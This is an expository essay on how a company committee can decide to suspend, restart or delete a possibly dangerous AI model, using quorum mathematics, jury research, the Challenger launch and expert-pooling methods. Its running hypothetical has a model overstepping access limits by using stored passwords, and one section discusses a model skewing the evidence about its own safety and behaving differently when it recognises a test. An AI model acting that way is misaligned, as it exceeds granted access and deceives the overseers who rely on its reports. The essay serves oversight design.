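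It also applies to stopping, because when any one person can block something, the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, and their mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. They cite the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members can each veto a resolution, and a Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the dead only if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. The committee shows the same effect when it stops 79% of safe models under a quorum of one.

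The unilateralist's curse is milder for actions that people can undo, such as suspending a model, than for publishing its weights, which they can't undo. Bostrom and colleagues note that even with reversible actions, the curse wastes resources and can lead opposing sides to keep reversing each other's decisions.

Reversibility also lowers C. If C is 1 for a needless month-long suspension, it is about 1/30 for a day's halt and about 1/720 for an hour's. With L still at 99, the best quorum falls from three for the month to two for the day and one for the hour. This supports letting a single engineer halt the model for an hour, but only if the harm might come within that hour. If the danger is spread evenly over the month, an hour's halt prevents the same small share of the harm as of the work, so the ratio of L to C stays at 99 and the best quorum stays at three.

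To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who could act alone should become less willing to do so. They can share their evidence, defer to an existing institution or hold a majority vote. In the paper's simulations, a vote came close to the best possible result. People who can't communicate can instead imagine that they are the most optimistic member of the group and ask whether the action still looks worthwhile. With two people, each should act only if they estimate the action's value at above 0.54, rather than above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

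In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research (work with genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. No laboratory had to judge the danger alone, and none restarted because its scientists were the most optimistic.

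The main objection is historical. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that even Bostrom and colleagues doubt whether their principle would have improved the past, because many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful defiance better than failures. They add that when other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, the curse can bring the number of such actions closer to the right level.

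That reply applies differently to stopping and releasing. An employee who wants to halt a profitable model faces pressure from managers and colleagues, so employees probably use such a power too rarely, whereas a company expects money and attention for releasing a model. The historical objection is therefore a better argument for letting one party stop a model than for letting one party release it.

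### When members vote against their own evidence

So far, members have voted according to their own evidence. But a careful member may notice that a vote matters only when it changes the result. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) uses this point to challenge the belief that unanimous juries protect innocent defendants.

If all twelve jurors must agree to convict, one juror's vote changes the verdict only when the other eleven have voted to convict. A juror with mild doubts might reason that those eleven have seen something that suggests guilt, and so vote to convict too. If every juror reasons this way, the jury may convict even though many jurors had doubts.

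A company creates the same problem if it requires all seven members to agree before a suspended model can restart. Suppose one member has found evidence of danger. That member's vote changes the outcome only if the other six vote to restart. If those six are voting on their own evidence, the probability of danger is then about 0.005%, far below the 1% threshold, so the member should vote to restart despite the evidence. But if everyone always voted to restart, the votes would contain no information, and each member would again have reason to vote on their own evidence.

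Game theory looks for a pattern of voting, called an equilibrium, from which no member gains by departing alone. Let σ be the probability that a member who has evidence of danger nevertheless votes to restart. Such members are willing to vote either way only if, when their vote is decisive, the probability of danger exactly equals the action threshold. With a 5% prior and L = 99, this means

(1/19) × 4 × [(0.2 + 0.8σ) / (0.8 + 0.2σ)]^6 = 1/99

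The left side is the odds of danger, starting with the prior. The 4 represents the member's own evidence. The bracket represents the evidence from one other member's vote to restart, and it is raised to the sixth power because there are six other members. The solution is σ = 0.42.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven must agree to run the model, honest votes | 0.001% | 79% | 0.75 |
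| All seven must agree to run the model, strategic votes | 1.2% | 58% | 0.61 |
| Three can stop the model, honest votes | 0.5% | 15% | 0.16 |

Strategic voting lowers the expected loss of unanimity by avoiding some needless stops. It works much like the advice to imagine being the most optimistic member of a group. But it makes a missed stop about 950 times more likely, which defeats the purpose of demanding unanimity. A quorum of three does better on both errors. Enlarging the committee doesn't help, since twelve strategic members would miss 1.4% of dangerous models. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that the probability of convicting an innocent person can also rise with the size of the jury. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* notes that unanimity never brings that probability to zero, however large the jury.

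A well-chosen quorum makes strategic voting unnecessary, because each member can vote on private evidence without guessing what the others know. If three of seven members can stop the model, a vote is decisive when exactly two of the other six want to stop. In that case, a member with evidence of danger faces a 1.3% probability that the model is dangerous and should vote to stop, while a member with evidence of safety faces less than 0.1% and should vote to keep it. Under majority rule, members can't always vote on their own evidence, because a member with evidence of safety who breaks a 3–3 tie also faces a 1.3% probability and should vote to stop.

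Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether real people reason this way. Groups of three and six faced a decision like a jury's and decided by majority or unanimity, with or without a discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted for the equivalent of conviction although their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicted. But the theory also predicted that unanimity would lead to more wrongful convictions than majority rule, and it led to fewer. The experiment is good evidence that some people vote strategically, but not that unanimity always backfires.

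Real juries also differ from the 1998 model in that jurors talk before they vote, and a jury that can't agree produces a mistrial, not an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) added each of these features to the model and found that, under fairly general conditions, honest voting becomes reasonable again and unanimity performs well. A failed restart vote is similar to a mistrial, since the AI stays suspended and the committee can vote again. A member with doubts then risks only a short further delay by voting no, which makes it easier to follow the evidence.

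Discussion can remove the problem if the members want the same thing. They share what each has found, calculate one probability from all of it and vote the same way, so almost any quorum gives the same result. This fails if they disagree about the losses. A member who cares mostly about the company's lead may play down a worrying test result, and one who fears extinction may exaggerate it. Feddersen later said, in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), that requiring unanimity didn't seem to encourage discussion as well as some people had thought.

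### Few to stop, many to restart

Many proposals let a small number of people stop a system but require broad agreement to restart it. Some of this asymmetry is needed just to keep the two rules consistent. If any three members of a seven-person committee can stop the model, it runs only when at least five want it to. If the company also lets any four members restart it, then when four want it running and three don't, the three can suspend it in the morning and the four can restart it in the afternoon, on the same evidence. To prevent this, the number of votes needed to stop and the number needed to restart must add up to at least eight. So if three votes can stop the model, restarting it must take at least five, and if one vote can stop it, restarting it must take all seven.

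The investigation may change the restart quorum by changing the probability of danger. With L = 99 and members who detect danger as before, the best restart quorum depends on that probability before the members add their own judgement:

| Probability of danger after the investigation | Best restart quorum |
|---|---|
| 0.3% to 4% | Four |
| 4% to 39% | Five |
| 39% to 91% | Six |
| Above 91%, up to about 99% | Seven |

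Requiring a unanimous vote to restart makes sense only when the model is already very likely to be dangerous, and the company should then be repairing it instead of voting to restart it. Five votes is a sensible threshold to set in advance because it suits a wide range of cases. A company could lower it to four if outside reviewers confirm that the fault is gone.

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a government-run AI project follows the same principle. The board would decide reversible, lower-risk matters by simple majority, such as whether to approve a new evaluation method. It would need a supermajority for more consequential and potentially irreversible decisions, such as using a newly trained model internally or resuming training after a pause. A supermajority would also have to approve each checkpoint in a model's development, including any expansion of its access to systems or data. In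 the password case, restoring the model's network access would need a supermajority.

Restarting the model should be treated as an irreversible decision because the model may do irreversible harm once it is running again. Suspending it mostly causes delay, so under the proposal's distinction a suspension would need only a simple majority. The threshold recommended in the quorum table is lower, at three votes out of seven, but the proposal also lets an individual employee order a brief halt, which makes up for some of the difference.

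Deletion needs a higher quorum than suspension because deleting a safe model does much more harm than suspending one. If that harm is 100 instead of 1, a missed stop is no longer worse than a needless one, and the best quorum rises to five. In practice the case for deletion is weaker still, since the alternative is usually to leave the model suspended, not to let it run. A company could therefore require three votes to suspend the model, five to restart it and at least five to delete it.

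Rocket launch procedures go much further than this. Before lift-off, the launch director asks every station whether it is ready, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues use this as a model for AI companies because the person who objects doesn't have to win an argument.

The rule suits rockets for reasons that only partly apply to the committee. Each station reports on its own equipment, so the engineer responsible for fuel may know about a leak that no other station can see, and the other stations' approval is no evidence against it. Holding a launch also usually does little harm compared with losing the rocket. The stations have fairly clear criteria, so they can keep false alarms rare. If seven stations each raise a false alarm 1% of the time, they needlessly hold 7% of launches. The committee's members all judge the same model, and with a false-alarm rate of 20%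 each, they would stop 79% of safe models under this rule.

A company could get some of the benefit by giving each member a separate part of the system to check. One might check the logs, another the model's access to passwords and a third the code it has written for its successor. A member's veto makes sense when it is based on a specific finding in their area, such as incomplete logs. All seven should vote on whether the model is safe overall.

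### Sabotage, alarm fatigue and deadlock

Giving a few people the power to stop a model lets them misuse it. If each of seven members has an independent 2% chance of working for a rival or giving in to blackmail, the chance that at least one does is 13%, and the chance that at least three do is about 0.03%. A three-vote requirement is therefore much harder to exploit than a single veto, unless the same rival can reach several members at once.

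Hastings-Woodhouse considers an alternative to letting any employee halt training immediately, in which employees send requests to halt training to a team that must review them quickly. This prevents one dishonest person from stopping the work, but it fails if the harm occurs before the review. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the immediate halt as more cautious because researchers can't yet rule out a very fast loss of control.

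Frequent needless stops can also change how people behave. With a 5% prior, only 6% of the stops under a quorum of one would involve a dangerous model. The share rises to 26% under a quorum of three and 60% under a quorum of four. Even the quorum of three, the best in the table, would therefore make about three needless stops for every justified one. Staff may come to treat every suspension as a nuisance, and members may wait for stronger evidence before voting to stop.

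This alarm fatigue can turn the balanced members in the earlier example into reluctant ones. With the quorum still at three, the committee would miss 23% of dangerous models, up from 0.5%. The company might see fewer needless stops and conclude that its committee had improved. To check, it could occasionally give members a test case with a known answer and see how many vote to stop.

If restarting requires many votes, a few members can keep a safe model suspended indefinitely. The Soviet Union similarly used its veto repeatedly to block new members in the early years of the United Nations. If a seven-member committee needs five votes to restart a model and five to delete it, a 4–3 split in either direction leaves the model switched off and its future undecided. Requiring unanimity makes this worse, because a single member could demand something unrelated in exchange for a restart vote.

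Absences can cause a deadlock even when nobody objects. Bostrom and colleagues mention committees that can't meet unless every member attends, which lets anyone block a decision by staying away. If the restart rule requires five votes out of seven, a member's absence counts as a vote against restarting. If it requires five-sevenths of those present, supporters of a restart could call the meeting when opponents are away. The company can avoid both problems by keeping the five-vote requirement and naming a substitute for each member in advance.

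## Getting evidence and dissent before the committee

Even the best stopping quorum fails if the facts that would change members' votes never reach them. The committee therefore needs a procedure for the days before the vote. In the password case, where an executive has already halted the model overnight, that procedure could take two days:

1. The chair writes down the question, the options, the deadline and what happens if the members miss it. Here the question is whether to suspend the model for three months, and the model stays off until they answer.
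2. Each member privately writes down a probability that the model is dangerous, the reasons for it, and any facts that colleagues may not have.
3. The chair circulates the facts but keeps the estimates sealed, and members question the people who collected the evidence.
4. One person makes the strongest case for restarting the model, and another makes the strongest case for suspending it.
5. Members read one another's estimates and reasons without names, then revise their own in private.
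6. They vote in writing, all at the same time.
7. The chair records each vote with its reasons, and asks those who lost what later evidence would show that they were right.

The record also guards against judging a decision by how it turned out, which Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* calls outcome bias.

### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose all seven committee members know three reassuring facts: the model has worked well for months, it passed its last evaluation, and nobody has found any damage. Each member also knows one worrying fact that the others don't, such as a similar incident in March or an incomplete log. Each member sees three reasons to continue and one to stop, but together they have seven reasons to stop. Psychologists call this a hidden profile because the members can see the best choice only by combining what they know.

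In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and each rival had four. In 18 groups, every student read everything, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each student read only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones. Each group still had all the facts between its members, and the researchers had warned them that their information might differ, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

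Discussion often made matters worse. In one version of the experiment, 61% of students preferred candidate B before talking and 75% afterwards. They then remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already known, but hardly any more of the bad ones. A fact that four people know is more likely to come up than a fact that one person knows, and people mostly mention facts that support their own preference.

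Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind. They found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information, according to Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024) in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* that the correlation between how many of the unshared facts came out and the quality of the decision was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was only 0.25 for the share of the discussion spent on those facts. This suggests that a chair should make sure every fact comes out once before worrying about how long the group discusses each.

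More talking time may not help much. In an experiment by Sharika and colleagues, 44 groups chose a candidate for a university post, and 23 chose correctly. The successful groups talked for about nine minutes and the others for about eight, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Changing the order of discussion had a larger effect. Nicholson and colleagues describe two experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) that varied when people learned one another's preferences. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* reports another experiment, in which students had to solve a murder mystery and the researchers varied what they told the students about the evidence.

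| What the researchers varied | Found the best answer | Found it in the comparison condition |
|---|---|---|
| People didn't learn the others' preferences, or did | 61% | 28% |
| Groups exchanged facts before preferences, or preferences first | 40% | 7% |
| Groups believed the evidence was sufficient, or insufficient | 67% | 35% |

The first two rows are why the estimates stay sealed while members share facts. The last row is harder to use because a chair can't honestly promise that the evidence about the password incident will settle the matter. But the chair can split the decision into questions that have answers, such as how often saved copies of the model use a password they find.

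Sharing every fact does not ensure a good decision. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people part of the information about a hiring decision, then a record of a discussion that contained all of it. Participants hardly ever found the best candidate, because they gave more weight to facts that fitted their existing preference. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even if their members shared all their information.

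Asking members for written estimates before they have seen all the evidence shows the chair who really disagrees. Writing down a number could commit members to it, but most will form an opinion as soon as they hear of the incident anyway. Asking for a probability rather than a vote, and promising that they can revise it privately later, should make it easier for them to change their minds.

A tight deadline makes the problem worse. *Shared Information Bias* explains that people who want to reach a conclusion quickly, for example because time is short, rely even more on information the whole group already has. Keeping the model off until the vote gives the members time without leaving the danger in place.

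### The evening before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it. President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission to investigate, and its report describes how the decision to launch was made the evening before.

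Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, feared that the O-rings would be too stiff to seal in the cold. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was below freezing. In a telephone conference, Thiokol recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. NASA's booster managers challenged the recommendation, and one asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April.

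Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer. The senior manager present told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend the launch without including the engineers who still objected.

Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, testified that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof. Normally a contractor had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening the engineers had to prove that it wasn't. They couldn't, because nobody had ever launched a shuttle in such cold. If the burden had stayed with those who wanted to launch, the same lack of evidence would have kept the shuttle on the ground. Requiring 99% certainty of disaster before delaying a launch, for example, would mean treating a needless delay as 99 times worse than the loss of the shuttle and its crew.

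Better use of existing data would have strengthened the engineers' case. According to the Commission, managers had looked for a link with temperature only among flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no pattern. When investigators added the undamaged flights, they found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below but only three of 20 at 66°F or above.

The officials who gave final approval didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against the launch or that its engineers still objected. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. The rule that a single "no-go" holds a launch didn't stop this one, because the managers who heard the objection settled it at their own level.

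An AI company could prevent this by letting staff write to the committee directly. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dissent channel in which a surrogate presents an engineer's objection, so that the engineer can remain anonymous, and someone has to resolve it. Urgent warnings can go by a separate route. The US government set up a system for critical intelligence in 1959 and, within a year, cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

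### Groupthink or routine

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea of groupthink in 1972. He argued that members of close-knit groups can want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. They keep doubts to themselves, put pressure on anyone who objects, and take silence for consent. Later writers applied the idea to Challenger, and the pressure on Thiokol's head of engineering seems to fit it.

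In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation. Engineers had found O-ring damage as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it and judged it acceptable. Flights continued, and each safe return made the next instance of damage look more ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On her account, the managers were applying NASA's usual rules for technical arguments, not knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. The engineers' incomplete data and sense of unease didn't satisfy those rules.

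Vaughan's account fits the evening better. The engineers objected openly to people at another organisation hundreds of miles away, so this was hardly a close-knit group hiding its doubts. But routine alone doesn't explain why Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation within about half an hour, after their most important customer complained.

The theory of groupthink has also done poorly in tests. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* examines why an idea so popular with textbook writers and journalists had led to so little empirical research. Janis developed it largely from famous failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, and signs of excessive agreement are easy to find in a decision already known to have gone badly. In a 1977 laboratory test by Matie Flowers, groups considered fewer facts and solutions when leaders promoted their own view early. Group cohesion, the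 central cause in Janis's theory, made no clear difference. The theory as a whole therefore has weak support, but its advice that leaders withhold their opinions at first is sound.

The right precautions depend on why committee members don't object. If they feel pressure to agree, private estimates and anonymous objections should help. If they have become used to minor incidents, all seven may sincerely believe that a model that ignored small limits ten times without causing damage is safe to keep. In that case, they need a limit set before the first incident, or an outsider who isn't used to such incidents.

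### Anonymous rounds, devil's advocates and outsiders

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to pool experts' judgments without group pressure. Experts give estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the method in 1999 and found that Delphi was more accurate than an average of people's first estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and equal in two. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties.

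Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, so the committee needn't follow it exactly. One anonymous round before the vote takes little time and probably provides part of the benefit. How to combine the final estimates into a single probability is a separate question.

Devil's advocates have a more mixed record. *Information sampling and group decision making*, by Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, describes an experiment in which each group member had to argue for one candidate and against the others. The groups shared more information, but Nicholson and colleagues report that the decisions were no better. Nicholson and colleagues also describe an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply talked, but also had more personal friction.

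Genuine disagreement seems to work better. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups of three in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even when nobody initially preferred the right candidate. Stasser and Titus, by contrast, found no benefit from splitting support between two wrong candidates. All seven of their successful groups with unshared facts had at least two members who preferred the best candidate from the start, so a lone dissenter with the right answer may need an ally.

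A chair can't order people to disagree sincerely, but can see from the sealed estimates who already does. In step four, the members with the highest and lowest estimates of danger could each argue for their own view. If all seven estimates are close together, someone from outside should argue the other side, because an insider arguing for a view they don't hold is likely to be easier to dismiss.

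Nicholson and colleagues tested another technique, related to the premortem. They asked groups in a hiring exercise to imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong, explain why, and consider what they could change. These groups shared more information and made better decisions. A committee about to restart the model could spend half an hour explaining why an imagined restart had ended in disaster, and another half-hour explaining why an imagined suspension had been a serious mistake.

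No comparable experiments have tested outside evaluators. Nicholson and colleagues list making groups accountable to an outside audience among the methods that failed to improve decisions, so an evaluator who only watches may achieve little. Evaluators who can run their own tests and read the raw logs are more useful, because they may find facts that none of the seven members has. But groups tend to neglect information that their members don't all have at the start, so the evaluators should present their findings to all seven in person, without going through the company's staff.

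These laboratory experiments are good at showing how facts get lost, but they can't show how much a procedure would improve a real decision about AI. Lumen Learning notes that experimenters have generally given groups more information than they would have in real life. Most of the groups were also strangers choosing between imaginary candidates.

### Who has to prove what

After Thiokol's engineers failed to prove that the launch was unsafe, NASA treated it as safe enough. Requiring a safety case prevents this, because the people who want to use a system must make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Hastings-Woodhouse would require one at every checkpoint in the development of powerful AI.

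For the password case, the main claim might be that running the model for the next month without access to stored passwords carries less than a 1% chance of serious harm. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the model can't obtain a password in any other way and that engineers would notice an attempt within minutes. Each needs its own evidence. Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, reasons a claim may be false even though its evidence looks good. One example is that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

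If the chance of danger is 5% before the investigation and the action threshold is 1%, the odds of danger must fall from 1 to 19 to 1 to 99. The evidence therefore has to be at least 5.2 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. Suppose a safe model passes a test 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes it 20% of the time. A safe model is then 4.5 times as likely to pass, so one pass isn't quite enough evidence, but passes on two such independent tests would be.

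The most serious objection to requiring a safety case is that nobody may be able to make one for a new technology, which would turn the requirement into a ban. Ziosi and colleagues point to the lack of a stable scientific consensus on frontier AI, so a company can't simply show that it has followed an accepted standard. But if the engineers can't show that the model is safe with access to every internal system, they may still be able to show that it is safe on one isolated project, and the committee can allow that use.

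A safety case can also reassure people without making them safer. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 concluded that the document had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

### Checking that the committee understands

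The committee could make a similar mistake by approving a long and impressive safety case that its members don't understand. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest making decision-makers show their understanding before they decide. They argue that a finished safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system, because companies are under pressure to decide quickly and AI can now write documents that look coherent whether or not a person has thought them through.

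Under their proposal, each decision-maker writes a short statement claiming to understand enough to make this decision. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for facing this decision instead of another. Members could fully understand the first three and still answer the wrong question, for instance by spending two days on whether to restart the model when the better question is which tools it should have.

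To support the claim, the decision-maker has to demonstrate five abilities. Applied to the password case, they might lead to questions like these:

| Ability | Question for a committee member |
|---|---|
| Reason | Which two pieces of evidence matter most, and why does the conclusion follow from them? |
| Explain | How would you describe the argument for restarting to an employee who wasn't in the meeting? |
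| Predict | What would happen to the argument if the model also had access to email? |
| Challenge | What is the most likely way for the safety case to be wrong? |
| Revise | If the main test proved worthless, what restrictions would you want instead? |

Members don't have to understand every detail. They can rely on an engineer's judgement about a test if they know what part the test plays in the argument and can say why they trust the engineer. Each member keeps a list of what they don't understand and notes whether the decision depends on it. A member may not need to know how a test works internally, but probably does need to know whether the model could have recognised it as a test. When the decision depends on something a member doesn't understand, they should find out, rely on someone else's judgement and say why, or refuse to decide.

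The statement can also include unease that a member can't yet explain. Barrett and colleagues treat such unease as a reason to search for something the safety case has left out. If the unease remains after the search, it counts as a defeater. A rule like that could have helped Boisjoly and his colleagues, who had good reason to worry about the cold but too little data to prove the danger.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robot manufacturer that wanted an AI agent to write its software. Four people, supported by two others, played the experts and the decision-makers over 12 weeks. They began with a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that one of its models couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly working against the people in charge of it. That case assumed Google's own oversight. The team also took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion of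 damage, while the robot manufacturer wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team couldn't make a convincing case for using the agent, so they instead asked only whether to invest in better controls and gather more evidence.

While writing the statements, team members also found that they still didn't understand parts of a safety case they had worked on. This is encouraging, but nobody has yet given the tests to a decision-maker, so we don't know whether passing them leads to better decisions. Barrett and colleagues also leave open what happens when a chief executive relies on a chief technology officer, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. The seven members could shorten that chain by questioning the engineers directly.

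### When the AI helped produce the evidence

Unlike the O-rings on Challenger, an AI model can help produce the evidence about its own safety. The company's staff use the model every day, so it may have written the program that searches the logs, summarised the test results or drafted part of the safety case. If it is dangerous, it may have used that work to make itself look safer than it is.

Suppose again that there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. A safe model gets a clean report 95% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time. A clean report then lowers the probability of danger to about 0.6%, below the 1% threshold, and the committee can restart the model. But suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of being able to influence the report, and that if it can, it gets a clean report as often as a safe model does. A clean report then lowers the probability of danger only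 to 2.8%, and the model should stay off. With these figures, a clean report is no longer enough to justify a restart once the chance of such influence exceeds about 10%.

A worrying report keeps most of its value even if it may have been influenced. It would raise the probability of danger to 49% if influence were impossible and to 33% if there were an even chance of influence, both far above the threshold. The committee can therefore act on a worrying report from a compromised process, but it needs to check a reassuring one in some other way.

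Barrett and colleagues want safety cases to state where each piece of evidence came from and why it can be trusted. For the password case, the security team could mark everything the model wrote, ran or summarised. People working without that model would then redo any of this work that the restart depends on, perhaps using a different model for routine tasks. In another of the paper's exercises, the decision-maker defends the safety case without AI assistance. If none of the seven can do that, they are relying solely on the AI for the claim that the argument holds.

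## Reconciling experts who disagree

Three experts advise the committee in the password case. They have read the same logs and safety case, but their estimates of the chance that the model is dangerous are 1%, 10% and 50%. Before the seven members combine these estimates, they should find out why the experts differ, because a vote won't settle a dispute about what the logs contain, and more data won't help if the dispute is about values.

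### Sorting the disagreement

| What the experts disagree about | In the password case | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Whether the model had opened forbidden systems before | Check the records, then pool the estimates that remain |
| How the world works | Whether a fault like this stays narrow, as in ordinary software, or spreads to other limits | Ask what each theory predicts and test where the predictions differ |
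| What the options would achieve | Whether removing passwords would contain the model | Try the option on a small scale |
| Values | How a month of lost work compares with a small risk to future generations | Bargain, or use a method for moral uncertainty |
| Words | Whether "dangerous" means having the fault or doing damage this month | Agree on a definition |

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied why speakers disagree about AI in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break each speaker's argument into premises and compare optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones. They counted a disagreement as a root if it would remain after the speakers had settled all the others. On the risk that AI destroys humanity, 40% of the roots were about cause and effect and 26% were about forecasts. Another 19% were about current facts, though these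 made up 39% of the premises, and 11% were about values.

One comparison is between the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They differ mainly over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AI systems could contain a bad one. Four of their other disagreements would disappear if they agreed about the speed of improvement.

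The speakers were guests on one podcast, and the analysis covers only what they chose to argue in public. Values may also matter more than the 11% suggests, because speakers left about 42% of their value premises unstated and the language models had to infer them. But the results give the chair a good reason to ask the three experts what they expect to happen next, and why, before assuming that one of them cares less about safety.

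### Three ways to pool the estimates

Suppose the experts agree on what "dangerous" means and have no further evidence to share. The simplest way to pool their probabilities is to average them:

(1% + 10% + 50%) / 3 = 20.3%

Another way is to take the geometric mean of their odds. A probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so the three experts' odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Multiplying the three and taking the cube root gives

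(1/99 × 1/9 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.104

and converting back gives 0.104 / 1.104, or 9.4%. The median, the middle estimate, is 10%.

If the action threshold is 15%, the outcome depends on the formula, because the average is high enough to justify suspending the model but the geometric mean and the median are not. If the threshold is 1%, all three are high enough. Members should therefore calculate all three figures before debating which formula is best, since all three may lead to the same decision.

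When the choice does matter, it helps to see how each formula responds to an extreme estimate.

| Estimates | Average | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 9.4% | 10% |
| 0.001%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 1%, 10%, 99% | 36.7% | 32.5% | 10% |

The average is the right answer if exactly one expert has the correct theory and each is equally likely to be that expert. It also keeps a lone warning from being ignored, since with three experts the average can never fall below a third of the highest estimate. But it barely changes if an expert says one in 100,000 instead of 1%, although an expert who gives the lower figure is claiming to know far more.

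The geometric mean accounts for that difference. It also gives the same answer whether the experts pool their estimates before or after a new piece of evidence, provided they agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose a test result is five times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. With the geometric mean, the pooled probability rises to 34% in either order. With the average, it rises to 41% if each expert updates first, and to 56% if they average first. But a single expert who says 0% forces the geometric mean to 0%, which effectively lets that expert veto a shutdown.

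The median is the hardest to manipulate, because an expert who exaggerates from 50% to 99% doesn't change it. There is also some evidence that it improves accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the median of many people's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But using the median in a committee of seven brings back majority rule, because the median exceeds the threshold exactly when at least four estimates do. A stopping quorum of three is equivalent to using the third-highest estimate.

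None of the three formulas is suitable if the experts hold separate evidence. Suppose three experts all started at 5%, each found a different and independent warning sign, and each now says 10%. Every formula in the table returns 10%. But each sign roughly doubled the odds, and together they raise the probability to 33%. The experts should share what they found before they pool their estimates.

### Weighting experts by their record

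The formulas so far give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge uncertainty, and engineers and scientists have used it for hazards such as volcanic eruptions. The organisers first ask calibration questions whose answers they know but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives low, middle and high figures, choosing the low and high so that they think there is a 90% chance the true value lies between them.

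Each expert then receives two scores. One measures calibration, for instance whether about nine in ten true answers fell inside the expert's ranges. The other measures how narrow those ranges were, since anyone can capture the true answer by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration get no weight.

The outcome of the vote can depend on how much weight each expert gets. If experts who estimate 1%, 10% and 50% have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the weighted average is 8.6%. Reversing the weights raises it to 33.1%.

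The method depends on calibration questions that resemble the real one, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to test people on. The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether shorter-term questions could be used instead. It compared participants' accuracy on 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

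The choice of questions could also favour one side. On four questions about AI progress, specialists gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave 9.7%. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green technology, and they were about equally accurate over all the questions. An organiser could therefore give the specialists more weight simply by choosing questions about AI benchmarks.

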